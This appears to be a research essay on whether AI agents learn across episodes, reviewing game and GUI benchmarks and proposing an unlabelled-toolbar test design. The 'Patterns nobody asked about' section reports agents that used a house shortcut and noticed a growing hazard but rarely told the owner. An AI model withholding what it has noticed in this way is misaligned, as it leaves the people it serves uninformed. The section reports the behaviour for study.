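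Splitting Kimi K3's result by type of game makes it more convincing. The gain rose at least as much in the re-shuffled games (from +0.9 to +18.2) as in the fixed games (from −0.2 to +15.8). An agent that only replayed old moves should have done much better in the fixed games. The comparison still lacks a run with equally long records from a different game, so some of the benefit could come from general advice about exploring or from the extra text itself. These seem unlikely to account for most of it.

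Kimi K3's peak scores are much weaker evidence, because most of the peak didn't depend on learning between episodes. Without any memory, the model averaged only 31.9, but its best episode in a trial averaged 54.7, since at least one of five or ten attempts will usually go well. With full records, the peak rose to 63.3.

### Full records against summaries

Many agents store a summary of what happened because a full record is long. Li and colleagues compared full records with four methods that process them. Reflexion has the model write short lessons after each episode. ReasoningBank extracts reusable lines of reasoning, and Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) extracts sequences of steps from successful episodes. EvoTest, by He and colleagues, rewrites the agent's instructions. The table gives the learning gains for three models.

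| What the agent kept | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.3 | −5.1 | −0.1 |
| Full records | +16.9 | +11.4 | +5.9 |
| Reflexion | +14.8 | +11.6 | +3.6 |
| ReasoningBank | +8.3 | +12.3 | −0.4 |
| EvoTest | +1.8 | +9.4 | +7.4 |
| AWM | +4.8 | +0.7 | −2.9 |

Full records gave the largest gain with Kimi K3, but ReasoningBank gave a slightly larger one with Opus 5, as did EvoTest with GPT-5 Mini. Averaged over the three models, the gain was 11.4 points with full records and 10.0 with Reflexion. Summarising therefore seems to have brought no reliable benefit in these games, and it sometimes did harm.

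One run shows how the harm can arise. In GemForge, the player fuses gems into more valuable ones. An agent using EvoTest fused jade with opal once and got worthless slag. Its rewritten instructions later prohibited fusing any gems of the second or third tier, including combinations it had never tested. Its score stayed at 83 for the last three episodes, when the best possible was 791. With the original record, the agent could have seen that the rule rested on one failure. Li and colleagues point out that one case can't show that summarising caused the difference in the averages.

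### The same instance against a new one

Li and colleagues also made a version of each re-shuffled game that repeats one instance for ten episodes. This gives two learning slopes for the same games and rules. Replaying old moves can work in the repeated version but usually can't in the re-shuffled one.

| Model and harness | Slope, same instance | Slope, changing instances |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
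| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenCode | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Sonnet 5 ranks first among these agents when the same instance is repeated. When the instances change, it keeps less than half of its slope, while Opus 5 keeps about 86%. Sonnet 5 evidently learned a lot about particular situations that it couldn't use in new ones.

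The recorded games fit this explanation. In SynergyCorp, the player has to please a series of bosses, and traits visible on a boss's desk indicate which action will work. By the tenth episode, Opus 5 had learned this connection and applied it to bosses it had not encountered before, scoring the maximum of 137. In the same episode, Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch and scored 67. GPT-5 Mini made a more basic mistake in Poisoner. In three of its five episodes, it served the first dish on the menu at every banquet, although the dish in that position was sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected.

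The small differences deserve less weight because slopes on re-shuffled games varied between trials by one or two points in the main runs. The drop of 0.59 for Opus 5 and the rise of 0.41 for Qwen could both be chance. A quick learner can also have a low slope when the instance repeats, because it reaches near-perfect play early and has little room to improve over the rest of the ten episodes. This may be why GPT-5.6 Sol has a lower slope in Codex than in OpenCode on repeated instances, even though it generally played better in Codex.

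### Comparing agents with people

Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, without AI tools or code. The best human record for each game gives an average Max of 84.3. The highest average Max for any agent was 81.8, from Opus 5 in Claude Code.

But for each game, Li and colleagues compared the highest peak score among at least 21 people with the average peak score of an agent's three trials, so a person who got lucky once could set the human record for that game. Across all eligible participants, the average Max was 43.6 and the average learning gain was 10.4, compared with 81.8 and 27.1 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. Of the eleven models in OpenCode, only GPT-5 Mini had a lower Max than the average person. These results support the claim that the best people can find better strategies than current agents, but the average student learned less than most of the agents did.

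The same selection affects a comparison of how people and agents explore. After a drop in score, the top three human players in each fixed game set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that people recover from setbacks more readily. But the human figure is based on 39 drops, and people chosen for their high peak scores are bound to have set a record on some attempts.

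Each game also used one fixed seed, so every agent faced the same hidden rules and instances. This makes the comparison between agents fair for those rules and instances. The reported variation between trials reflects only the agents' randomness, so it doesn't show how the results would change if, for example, the king in Poisoner had different tastes. Five games carry half of the total weight, so an unusually easy or hard seed in one of them could change the rankings.

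### Giving up outdated knowledge

Keeping a rule is useful only while the rule holds. AdaExploreBench shows what happens to earlier knowledge when a rule changes. In this benchmark, a hidden rule determines which of four actions is best, and it changes partway through without notice. The software removes finished cases from the agent's context but keeps the results of the agent's own experiments. After the change, the context therefore contains both old and new experiments, with no label marking the old ones as out of date.

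Of the eight models that Wang and colleagues tested on it, six had learned enough before the change for it to lower their scores. In the first batch of cases after the change, these six models' scores fell by an average of 26.9 points. The scores recovered only partly, and in the last two batches each model was still between 6.9 and 19.2 points below its level before the change.

Wang and colleagues also had the agents report which factors mattered, and in which direction, just before the change and again at the end. The two reports were identical in 36.3% of the episodes they analysed, and in 65.6% of GPT-6 Luna's. Some of these agents presumably never noticed the change. Others may have had nothing to revise because they had overlooked the affected factor. The agents identified only 60.9% of the relevant factors on average, so this second explanation could account for many of these cases.

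Agents missed reversals more often than replacements. In 17.7% of episodes, they recognised that a new factor had replaced an old one but missed that another factor's effect had reversed. In only 4.1%, they recognised the reversal but missed the replacement. Recognising a reversal is harder because the agent must know the effect's direction both before and after the change. Similarly, if a software update moves the export command, an agent that follows its notes to the Share icon won't find the command there, which is a clear sign that the notes are wrong. If the update instead reverses what dragging a slider does, the agent will still find the slider in the place recorded in its notes, so the location gives no sign of the change.

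An agent can catch a reversal by repeating an old experiment and checking whether the result is the same. Agents that did this more often after the change were better at identifying what had changed, and this also held among episodes played by the same model, with a correlation of 0.37. The pattern doesn't prove that repeating experiments helped, because an agent that already suspects a change has more reason to check. When Wang and colleagues made agents experiment before every batch, the average number of distinct experiments rose from 33.9 to 53.8, but scores fell by 2.0 points.

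By contrast, leaving the finished cases in the agent's context raised scores by 9.4 points on average. Only Qwen3.8-27B did worse. It had also cut back its own experiments more than any other model, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it relied on evidence from before the change. A full record can therefore help or mislead an agent when the rules can change, because it keeps evidence for both the old rule and the new one.

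### Levels that build on one another

ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games with unexplained controls and goals, tests a different kind of carry-over. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and lets the player discover the basic controls, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Unlike a repeated instance, a new level can't be solved by replaying the actions that solved the last one.

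The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people needed. If people took $h_l$ actions on level $l$ and the agent took $a_l$, the agent's score for that level is

$$s_l=\min\left(1.15,\left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right),$$

according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. ARC Prize is the foundation that makes the benchmark. An agent that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Reasoning and calculation are free. The score for a game is the average over levels, weighted by level number, and an agent that doesn't finish every level can't get more than the weight of the levels it finished.

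In a game with five levels, suppose one agent needs twice the human number of actions on levels 1 and 2 and then matches people on the rest. It scores

$$\frac{(1+2)(0.25)+(3+4+5)(1)}{15}=85\%.$$

An agent that matches people on the first two levels but needs twice as many actions as they do on levels 3 to 5 scores 40%, so the weights favour an agent that explores a lot early on and then makes good use of what it found.

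The human figures come from people who were also learning the games as they played. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 458 participants, each of whom saw a game once and had a single attempt. The baseline for each level is roughly the median among those who completed it, so late-level baselines reflect only the players who got that far. In one public game, only 2 of 12 players finished. A score of 100% is above average human play, and OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

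*ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best model scored 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Models outside the top group scored far lower, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44%, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 35.00% and the latest DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%.

ARC Prize uses two harnesses for these scores. *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long conversations. The results table doesn't list the harness used for each score, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached its 100% with the Provider Adapter.

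Comparing the harnesses gives the best evidence of how much retained material contributes. For GPT-6 Astra at the same "high" reasoning setting, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter run also cost less than half as much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same pattern for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its earliest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

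The models improved while using less computation, so they must have used what they retained. But they could have used it within a level as well as across levels. A model that forgets its plan after each move will play badly even on the first level. Comparing runs that start at level 4 with an empty context to runs that start there with the record of levels 1 to 3 would isolate what the models learned from the earlier levels.

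The top scores are good evidence that the best models can work out unfamiliar controls quickly. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. But we can't tell from the scores how much general practice on such puzzles contributed. ARC Prize keeps 110 of its 135 games private and deliberately made them unlike the public ones, partly because of what happened with earlier versions of the benchmark. When tested on one of those versions, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned it. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material, and that a model trained on enough similar puzzles may need little adaptation during the test.

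### Patterns nobody asked about

In all of these tests, the agent is told to score well or win, so it has a reason to look for rules. An agent working through a day's office tasks gets no such instruction. It might encounter the same rule in every program, for instance that commands behind a grey icon always need a file to be open, and never notice that the rule recurs.

*Beyond the Task* (Rahman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether learning carries over to later tasks, using agents that control a robot in a simulated house and see through its camera. In each episode, the owner makes 24 requests, such as fetching glasses or finding keys, without naming the room where the item is. The house contains patterns that no request mentions: a shortcut to the right room (for example, an arrow on the floor that points to it, or rooms that come up in a fixed, repeating order), a clue to the owner's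 interests, and a hazard that grows over time. A matched version of each house has the same requests but none of these patterns.

The shortcut works on 20 of the 24 requests and points to the wrong room on the other four. The table shows how much more often each agent went to the right room first when the shortcut worked, how often the agent stated the pattern, and what happened when the shortcut misled it.

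| Agent | Gain in right first room | Episodes in which it stated the shortcut | Followed the shortcut when it was wrong | Same wrong room by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +23 points | 7% | 59% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +26 points | 67% | 53% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +14 points | 33% | 47% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +4 points | 13% | 32% | 22% |

GPT-6.1 Sol used the shortcut about as much as Gemini 4 Argon did but stated it in only one of 15 episodes. No agent told the owner about it. A tester who read only the notes or messages would have concluded that most agents had learned almost nothing.

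However, not all the gains show learning. Three of the five kinds of shortcut were visible cues: the arrow, a trail of footprints and a red door frame. An agent may follow an arrow the first time it sees one, because arrows usually point at something. Only the other two, the cycle of rooms and a single room containing most of the requested items, require an agent to connect several requests. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and the average over all five shortcuts can't distinguish learning from following a visible cue at first sight.

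They also interpret the agents' behaviour at the four misleading requests as a failure to become sceptical. But the first misleading request is request 14, and the shortcut is still right on seven of the ten requests after it, so following it is more likely to succeed than picking a room at random. AdaExploreBench is a much better test of whether agents give up outdated knowledge, because there the old rule permanently stops working.

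The agents said even less about patterns that didn't help with the requests. In 60 episodes with the patterns switched on, only one warning about the growing hazard reached the owner. The agents could recognise that the hazard was growing, because all of them described it that way when Rahman and colleagues showed them the images in order without a task. They hadn't simply forgotten what they saw, either. When given a checklist after the episode, GPT-6.1 Sol recognised 84% of the patterns, but it had mentioned only 2% of them in a handoff note.

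Adding one sentence to the first request, asking the agent to report any pattern or anything unusual, helped a lot. With it, GPT-6.1 Sol stated the shortcut in 53% of episodes. But it also led to more false reports. In houses with the patterns switched off, all four agents claimed a pattern more often, with Opus 5.5 rising from 33% to 79% of episodes. Any test that asks agents what they have learned therefore needs a version with no patterns to find.

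### From text to screens

None of these results comes from an agent working in ordinary software, and most don't involve images at all:

| Test | What the agent receives | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Learn2Play Bench | Written descriptions | Picks from a list of valid actions |
| AdaExploreBench | Text and numbers | Designs test cases and chooses among four actions |
| ARC-AGI-3 | A 64-by-64 grid of colours, sent as text | Uses up to seven actions, one of which selects a cell |
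| *Beyond the Task* | Camera images from a simulated house | Moves, looks, and picks up or places objects |

The text games describe the result of each action, whereas a GUI agent has to see it. Lu and colleagues' experiments with hidden mouse gains suggest that agents often miss it. An agent may also remember which control it needs but fail to click it. Similarly, in MC-EvoBench, the Minecraft test, poor basic control meant that the agent rarely got far enough for earlier experience to matter. Good results on text therefore suggest what a model could carry over if it saw and clicked reliably, but a GUI agent built on the same model may well do worse.

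Memory is also a bigger constraint for GUI agents. The full records that worked well for Kimi K3 already took about 1.3 million input tokens (units of text) per episode, and screenshots usually take far more room than short descriptions. After hundreds of steps, a GUI agent usually has to summarise or drop part of its record. Li and colleagues observed summaries turning one failure into a general ban in text agents, and this risk is more serious for GUI agents because they rely more on summaries. Agents in OpenCode could also write programs to analyse what they had seen and send several moves at once, which an agent limited to a mouse and keyboard cannot do.

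The measures themselves carry over to GUI tasks only with some loss. Games give graded scores, but most GUI tasks end in success or failure. Suppose an agent learns nothing and has a 50% chance of success in each of five episodes. The learning gain on one such task has a standard deviation of 50 points. Averaged over 20 tasks with three trials each, it still has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{50}{\sqrt{60}}\approx 6.5\text{ points}.$$

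An agent that learned nothing would then show a gain or loss of more than 6.5 points about a third of the time. A difference as large as the one between Kimi K3 with and without its records would probably still be visible. Counting probes or actions, as in the toolbar example and ARC-AGI-3, gives a finer measure from the same number of runs.

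## A test design that would separate the explanations

No published GUI benchmark appears to combine hidden properties, a series of tasks that share them, and control runs with altered memory. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of agent memory, concludes that current GUI tests cover long tasks fairly well but remain weak on conflicting histories and changes to the interface. The design below would cover both, using a simulated office program simple enough for a tester to calculate in advance how each kind of agent should perform.

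### The program and what it hides

The program opens on a start page with six unlabelled tabs, each leading to a different page, such as Budget or Invoices. Every page has the same toolbar of ten identical-looking buttons, as in the ten-button example, each with a different function. A typical task is to open the Budget page and export it as a PDF. The software randomly assigns pages to tabs and functions to buttons, which gives about 2.6 billion possible arrangements ($10! \times 6!$).

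Resting the pointer on a button shows its function. The instructions include this because the test measures how the agent learns the toolbar, not whether it discovers that labels exist. Opening a tab shows the page's name, and a Back button returns to the start page. The agent's first click on the toolbar counts as its answer. If the click is wrong, the program displays the name of the clicked function, leaves the document unchanged and lets the agent continue so the tester can see what the agent does next.

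An agent that searches in order needs at most 22 actions: six tab openings, five returns to the start page, ten looks at buttons and one click. A limit of 30 leaves room for mistakes. The limit should apply to actions that reach the program, not to the model's responses, because some harnesses allow several actions in one response.

The arrangement of the tabs and toolbar stays the same for six tasks. Each task needs a different page and a different function, so repeating the last task's clicks doesn't work. The software then rearranges the tabs and toolbar without notice, and the agent repeats the first two tasks. If the agent took notes, its entries for those two tasks are now outdated.

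Between tasks, the program returns to the start page with fresh documents. The reset also has to clear the list of recent files and any highlighting of the last button used. Otherwise the agent could read the answer off the screen without remembering anything.

### Four conditions

The tester runs each agent on every arrangement in four conditions, starting from a fresh copy each time. The conditions differ only in what the agent has available when a task begins:

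- **Memory kept:** the agent has its notes and whatever record of earlier tasks its harness normally preserves.
- **Memory erased:** the agent starts every task with nothing from earlier ones.
- **Memory from a different arrangement:** the agent gets the notes and records of another copy of itself, which did the same tasks with a different toolbar and different tabs.
- **Arrangement supplied:** the agent's memory is empty, but the instructions list what every button does and where every tab leads.

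The first three conditions repeat the earlier comparison of an agent's own notes with no notes and with irrelevant notes of similar length. Notes from another copy may contain both useful general advice and false facts, so comparing them with an empty memory shows only the net effect of the two.

The last condition shows whether the agent can do the task once it knows everything the test hides. An agent may fail even then. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 114 levels of six puzzle games without explaining the rules. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a card that stated the rules raised the share of rules it could state correctly from 43% to 88%, but raised the share of levels it completed only from 50% to 60%. Most of its failures were therefore not caused by ignorance of the rules. Using an office program should need much less planning than these puzzles, but an agent may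 still struggle to hit small buttons.

### What each kind of agent should do

The simplest measure, *first-action success*, is how often the first toolbar button the agent points at or clicks is the right one. An agent without information about the current arrangement can't expect to exceed 10%. The second measure, *first-click success*, is how often the first click is right, even if the agent looked around beforehand. The table gives both for the sixth task, with first-action success before the slash and first-click success after it.

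| Agent | Memory kept | Memory erased | Memory from a different arrangement | Arrangement supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoriser | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% | 100% / 100% |
| Within-task adapter, no lasting memory | 10% / 100% | 10% / 100% | 10% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Cross-task learner | 93% / 100% | 10% / 100% | 10% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Agent that can't operate the controls | about 30% / 30% | 10% / 30% | 10% / 30% | 30% / 30% |

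The memoriser clicks wherever the function was in some program from its training, although it can follow written instructions. The adapter and the learner both look before they click. The last agent works out the arrangement as well as the learner does, but it hits the intended button only 30% of the time and doesn't correct its misses. It might score about the same as a poor learner when memory is kept. Giving both agents the arrangement would tell them apart, because it would help the poor learner much more.

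The 93% is for a learner that examines buttons from left to right, stops when it finds the function it needs, and remembers everything it saw. By task $t$ it has seen the new function with probability $(t-1)/t$, because it has missed the function only if its button is further to the right than all the earlier targets. There is a further 10% chance that it has not seen the function but finds it on the first new button. First-action success therefore rises from 10% on the first task to 60% on the second and 93% on the sixth.

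The third measure is the number of probes before the first click. If the learner always checks a remembered button before clicking it, the expected number on task $t$ is

$$\frac{t-1}{t}+\frac{11}{t(t+1)}.$$

The first term is the single check when it remembers the function, and the second is the average number of new buttons it examines. Redrawing the arrangement after the sixth task sets the learner back to the beginning:

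| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 6 | Task 7, new arrangement | Task 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting memory | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Cross-task learner that checks its notes | 5.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 5.5 | 2.3 |

Recovery after the reshuffle is the fall from task 7 to task 8. A learner that clicks straight from its notes would get its first click right only 10% of the time on task 7, and would do just as badly on task 8 if it kept using the old notes. Giving it notes from a different arrangement would reveal the same habit earlier, on task 6. Those notes would cover the required function five times out of six and would then be right 10% of the time, so first-click success would be 25% instead of 100%.

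An agent that makes many probes on the first task may still be learning well. It could examine all ten buttons straight away and then go directly to the right one on every later task. This adds almost no probes overall, because a learner that stops as soon as it finds each function still examines 9.4 different buttons over the block. The tabs give a second score of the same kind, the number of wrong pages opened per task. An agent without memory opens 2.5 on average, while one with perfect memory opens none by the sixth task.

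The tester should also count repeated errors, such as clicking a button again after the program has shown that it is the wrong one. These errors are common in ordinary GUI tests. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) attributes 29.5% of 122 genuine failures mainly to repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same.

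Agents may repeat an error because they misread its cause. Zhang and colleagues' games include positions that can no longer be won, where the game rejects every move. They placed GPT-5.6 Sol in 24 such positions, and in two thirds of the runs it explained the rejections as missed clicks or similar slips. It recovered in 8 of the 24 positions, and in 23 with one added sentence stating that the board needed recovery. After a wrong click, the office program should therefore name the function. If nothing visible happened, an agent couldn't tell a wrong button from a missed one.

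If an agent does no better when it keeps its memory, the tester should read its notes. An agent that writes down the wrong lesson can get the same score as one that ignores a correct note, but the two need different fixes. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol retry lost levels with a summary of its previous attempt, all 24 summaries attributed the losses to execution or missing observations. None mentioned the real cause, that the board had run out of free spaces. No retry succeeded, whether the agent had the summary, the full history or nothing.

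### How many blocks to run

Suppose an agent's first click is right on 40% of tasks with its memory erased and on 60% with its memory kept. The standard formula for the number of independent episodes in each condition is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

where $p_1=0.4$, $p_2=0.6$ and $\bar p$ is their average. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The result is 97 episodes per condition. A rise from 40% to 50% would need 388. First-action success is much more sensitive, because without information about the arrangement it stays at 10%. A perfect learner reaches 60% on the second task, and about 14 episodes per condition would be enough to detect that.

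The episodes must be independent, and six tasks with the same arrangement are not. If an agent records the toolbar wrongly on the first task, it may fail the next five for the same reason. If the export button is on the far right, the agent sees the whole toolbar on its way there and finds later tasks easier. Six results from one block therefore contain less information than one result from each of six blocks.

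The usual correction multiplies the required number of episodes by the *design effect*, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of tasks per block and $\rho$ measures how similar the results within a block are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

| Similarity within a block ($\rho$) | Design effect | Episodes per condition | Blocks of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 97 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 194 | 33 |
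| 0.5 | 3.5 | 340 | 57 |
| 1 | 6 | 582 | 97 |

The value of $\rho$ is hard to guess in advance. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) assumes about 0.2 when planning a similar experiment on agents' histories. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports design effects from 2.4 to 12.4 for 13 repeated runs per coding task, which imply a $\rho$ from about 0.12 to 0.95. Ignoring this correlation can make results look far more precise than they are. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one on a reading test where many questions share a passage.

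A pilot run would give a rough value of $\rho$, and software such as the library described in *evalci* (2026) can simulate the power of a test with correlated items. The cautious choice is to run 97 blocks and treat each as a single observation. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) similarly treats a whole sequence of sessions as one unit in its test of coding agents' memory, and doesn't count repeated runs of a sequence as new units. Using the same 97 arrangements in all four conditions should also help, because the tester can compare results arrangement by arrangement. By Miller's formula, pairing two equally variable sets of scores with a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of their difference.

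With eight tasks per arrangement, the full test has 3,104 episodes. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured an average cost per OSWorld task of $0.71 for GPT-6 Astra and $0.11 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. At those prices, the test would cost about $2,200 with GPT-6 Astra and $340 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which an academic group could afford.

### Wrong verdicts

Even a correct calculation will mislead if the grader marks successes as failures. Dong and colleagues collected 150 runs that five public benchmarks had marked as failed, then asked language models and people to review the recordings. They judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 runs the agent had done the task but the checker rejected it, and in seven the task was broken. For example, one OSWorld task asked for the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery information.

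The share of wrong verdicts depends on who reviews the runs. It ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% across the four sets of reviewers on the 104 runs they all examined, which included every case where the two models disagreed. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often benchmarks pass runs that should have failed.

Such errors make real differences harder to detect. Suppose a checker wrongly failed 15% of successful runs (the 15.3% is instead a share of recorded failures). True success rates of 40% and 60% would then appear as 34% and 51%, and the tester would need 132 independent episodes per condition instead of 97. Errors that differ between conditions are worse because they can create a difference where none exists.

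The simulated program avoids much of this problem because it records the arrangement and every click, so the grader only has to look up whether the first click was on the right button. The audit gives this approach some support. WorkArena, which checks specific records in a business program, had no wrong verdicts among 24, although a grader with a 10% error rate would also make no errors in 24 verdicts about 8% of the time. The tester should also save every screenshot. When Dong and colleagues withheld the screenshots from the two model reviewers, one found 8 wrongly rejected successes instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

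The screenshots must also show what the agent's action did. Aggarwal and colleagues built a program that compares the intended mouse and keyboard inputs with those that arrive, and found several input errors in widely used tools. They also found that a very fast connection can capture the screen before the application has responded. In one run, a Save As window was missing from the first screenshot and appeared in the next, 5.8 seconds later, with no action in between. On the unlabelled toolbar, an agent could rest its pointer on the right button, get a screenshot without the label and move on. The harness should therefore wait for the application to draw the label before taking the screenshot.

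### Code and page structure

If the office program runs in a browser, the page's code may name each button's function even though the screen doesn't. An agent that reads this code, or a text version of the screen generated from it, can find the export button without probing and would look like a perfect learner on its first task. The tester can prevent this by giving buttons meaningless names in the code, keeping the arrangement on a separate server, and sending each label as part of the screen image only when the pointer is on the button.

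The first task also provides a check for leaks. Before the agent has examined anything, its first action should be right 10% of the time, so a clearly higher rate on first tasks means that information is leaking. This check would miss an agent that looks at one button before it reads the code, so the tester should also search the action logs.

Even without a leak, letting an agent write code changes what a test measures. Zhang and colleagues ran ten general-purpose models on their puzzles in two settings. In the first, the agent could only click, drag, type and use similar inputs. In the second, it could also run programs on the screenshots, but still had to make its moves with the mouse and keyboard. They prohibited access to the games' source code, page structure and hidden state in both. They checked every scored run and found no access to source code or answers.

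| Model | Objectives solved, mouse and keyboard only | Objectives solved, code allowed | Steps that used no code, when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.8% | 80.0% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.1% | 88.3% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 56.7% | 70.6% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 53.9% | 76.1% | 17.5% |

The last column counts only steps that look at the screen or use the mouse and keyboard. With code, some agents copied the board into a program and had it search for a solution. This changed the ranking, and GPT-5.6 Sol was below GPT-6 Sol in the first setting but above it in the second. Three of the ten models did slightly worse with code, partly because they gave up more often. The two settings also used different tools, so the gaps between them don't measure the effect of code alone.

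In the main setting for the office program, the agent should have only a mouse and keyboard. An agent that can run code could write a loop that visits all ten buttons and saves their labels to a file. That is a sensible way to learn a toolbar, but the agent could then look up the labels instead of remembering them. A tester who allows code should report those runs separately and delete or swap the agent's files along with its notes.

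### The harness

The format an agent must use for its actions can affect its score more than anything the test is meant to measure. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 55 OSWorld tasks with 126 combinations of action format, history and screenshots. Kimi K3 averaged 87.7 points out of 100 with separate commands that take pixel coordinates, and 32.7 with a single command that takes coordinates on a scale from 0 to 999. The same change raised Qwen3.8 Flash Next's score from 28.9 to 81.6. Which of the two models scores far better therefore depends on the action format.

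Many of these failures occurred before the agent had executed any action. In one run, Qwen3.8 Flash Next put its coordinates in brackets where the format required plain numbers. The harness rejected three attempts without explanation, and the episode ended with a score of zero. When Zhao and colleagues returned an error message in these cases, the model produced a valid action within three attempts 98.7% of the time. The office test should also return error messages, and it shouldn't count rejected commands as probes.

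A harness can also erase what the agent has learned. Zhao and colleagues found that replacing the full history with short descriptions of past actions lowered every model's score by 6.7 to 24.5 points when the model had only the current screenshot. The drop could be larger on the unlabelled toolbar. A description might include the agent moving its pointer to the third button but omit that the label there was "Print". The agent would then have to examine the same buttons again, and the tester might conclude that the model can't remember.

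All four conditions therefore need the same harness, and it would be better to repeat the whole test in at least two harnesses. A benefit from memory that appears in each harness is much stronger evidence than one that appears only in the developer's own tool. If a model scores low even when it is given the arrangement, the tester should fix the harness before drawing conclusions about learning.

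### Scripts, seeds and first-time users

Before testing any model, the tester can check the program with simple scripts. A script that clicks at random should be right 10% of the time. A script that looks from left to right should always succeed, using 5.5 probes on average. If either result differs from these figures, the program has a fault. *ARC-AGI-3* uses a similar check, requiring that up to a million random actions not complete any level after the first. For the office program, the left-to-right script would also confirm that every task is solvable within 30 actions.

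The random seeds should stay private, because anyone with the software and a seed can reconstruct the arrangement. In the competition version of ARC-AGI-3, agents run on undisclosed games in a sandbox without network access, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). Most commercial models can't be tested this way because they run on the developer's servers, which receive every screenshot. Since new arrangements are easy to generate, the tester can use each in only one round of testing, then publish it so that others can check the results.

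People who have never seen the program should take the test too. If they can't find the right button within 30 actions, the labels may be too small or the instructions unclear. One person is enough to show that a task is possible, as in LongPuzzleBench, where the only human player completed all 16 objectives, one of which took 2,500 presses and 52 restarts. But the office test would need a few dozen participants to show how people usually perform, and the tester should report their average as well as the best result.

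*Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (2023) offers a precedent for testing people in blocks. People recruited online played three to seven rounds under one hidden rule before moving on to a second and a third. The published results cover only the first rule. In the office test, practice on one arrangement could affect how people do on the next, so each participant should do only one block and its reshuffle.

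The tester can't erase a person's memory between tasks, but can make a similar comparison by giving the sixth task to other people as their first. The difference between the two groups' results on that task would show how much people gain from doing five earlier tasks in the program. That gain would include the effects of general familiarity with the program and memory of the arrangement, and results from the first task after the reshuffle would help separate the two.

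### What would still be unknown

An agent with perfect scores might still be using a search routine that its developer trained on thousands of similar toolbars. Testing for that would require a new kind of rule, and redrawing the same toolbar and tabs doesn't provide one.

The test also covers only part of what an agent can learn about an interface. It hides what buttons do and where tabs lead, and both become obvious after one look. A good result would therefore not show that an agent can learn how an unfamiliar control responds, which the moving-view tasks in LatentGUIWorld require.

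Running six short tasks in a row reveals little about how long an agent's memory lasts. An agent might remember the toolbar for an hour but forget it after a week of other work, once its harness has summarised its notes several times. The tester could measure this by putting unrelated tasks between the fifth and sixth, but each length of delay would need its own set of blocks.

The results also would not measure how useful this ability is in real software, where an agent can often guess correctly from convention. To measure that, testers would have to let the same agents practise in real programs, keeping their memory in some runs and erasing it in others.
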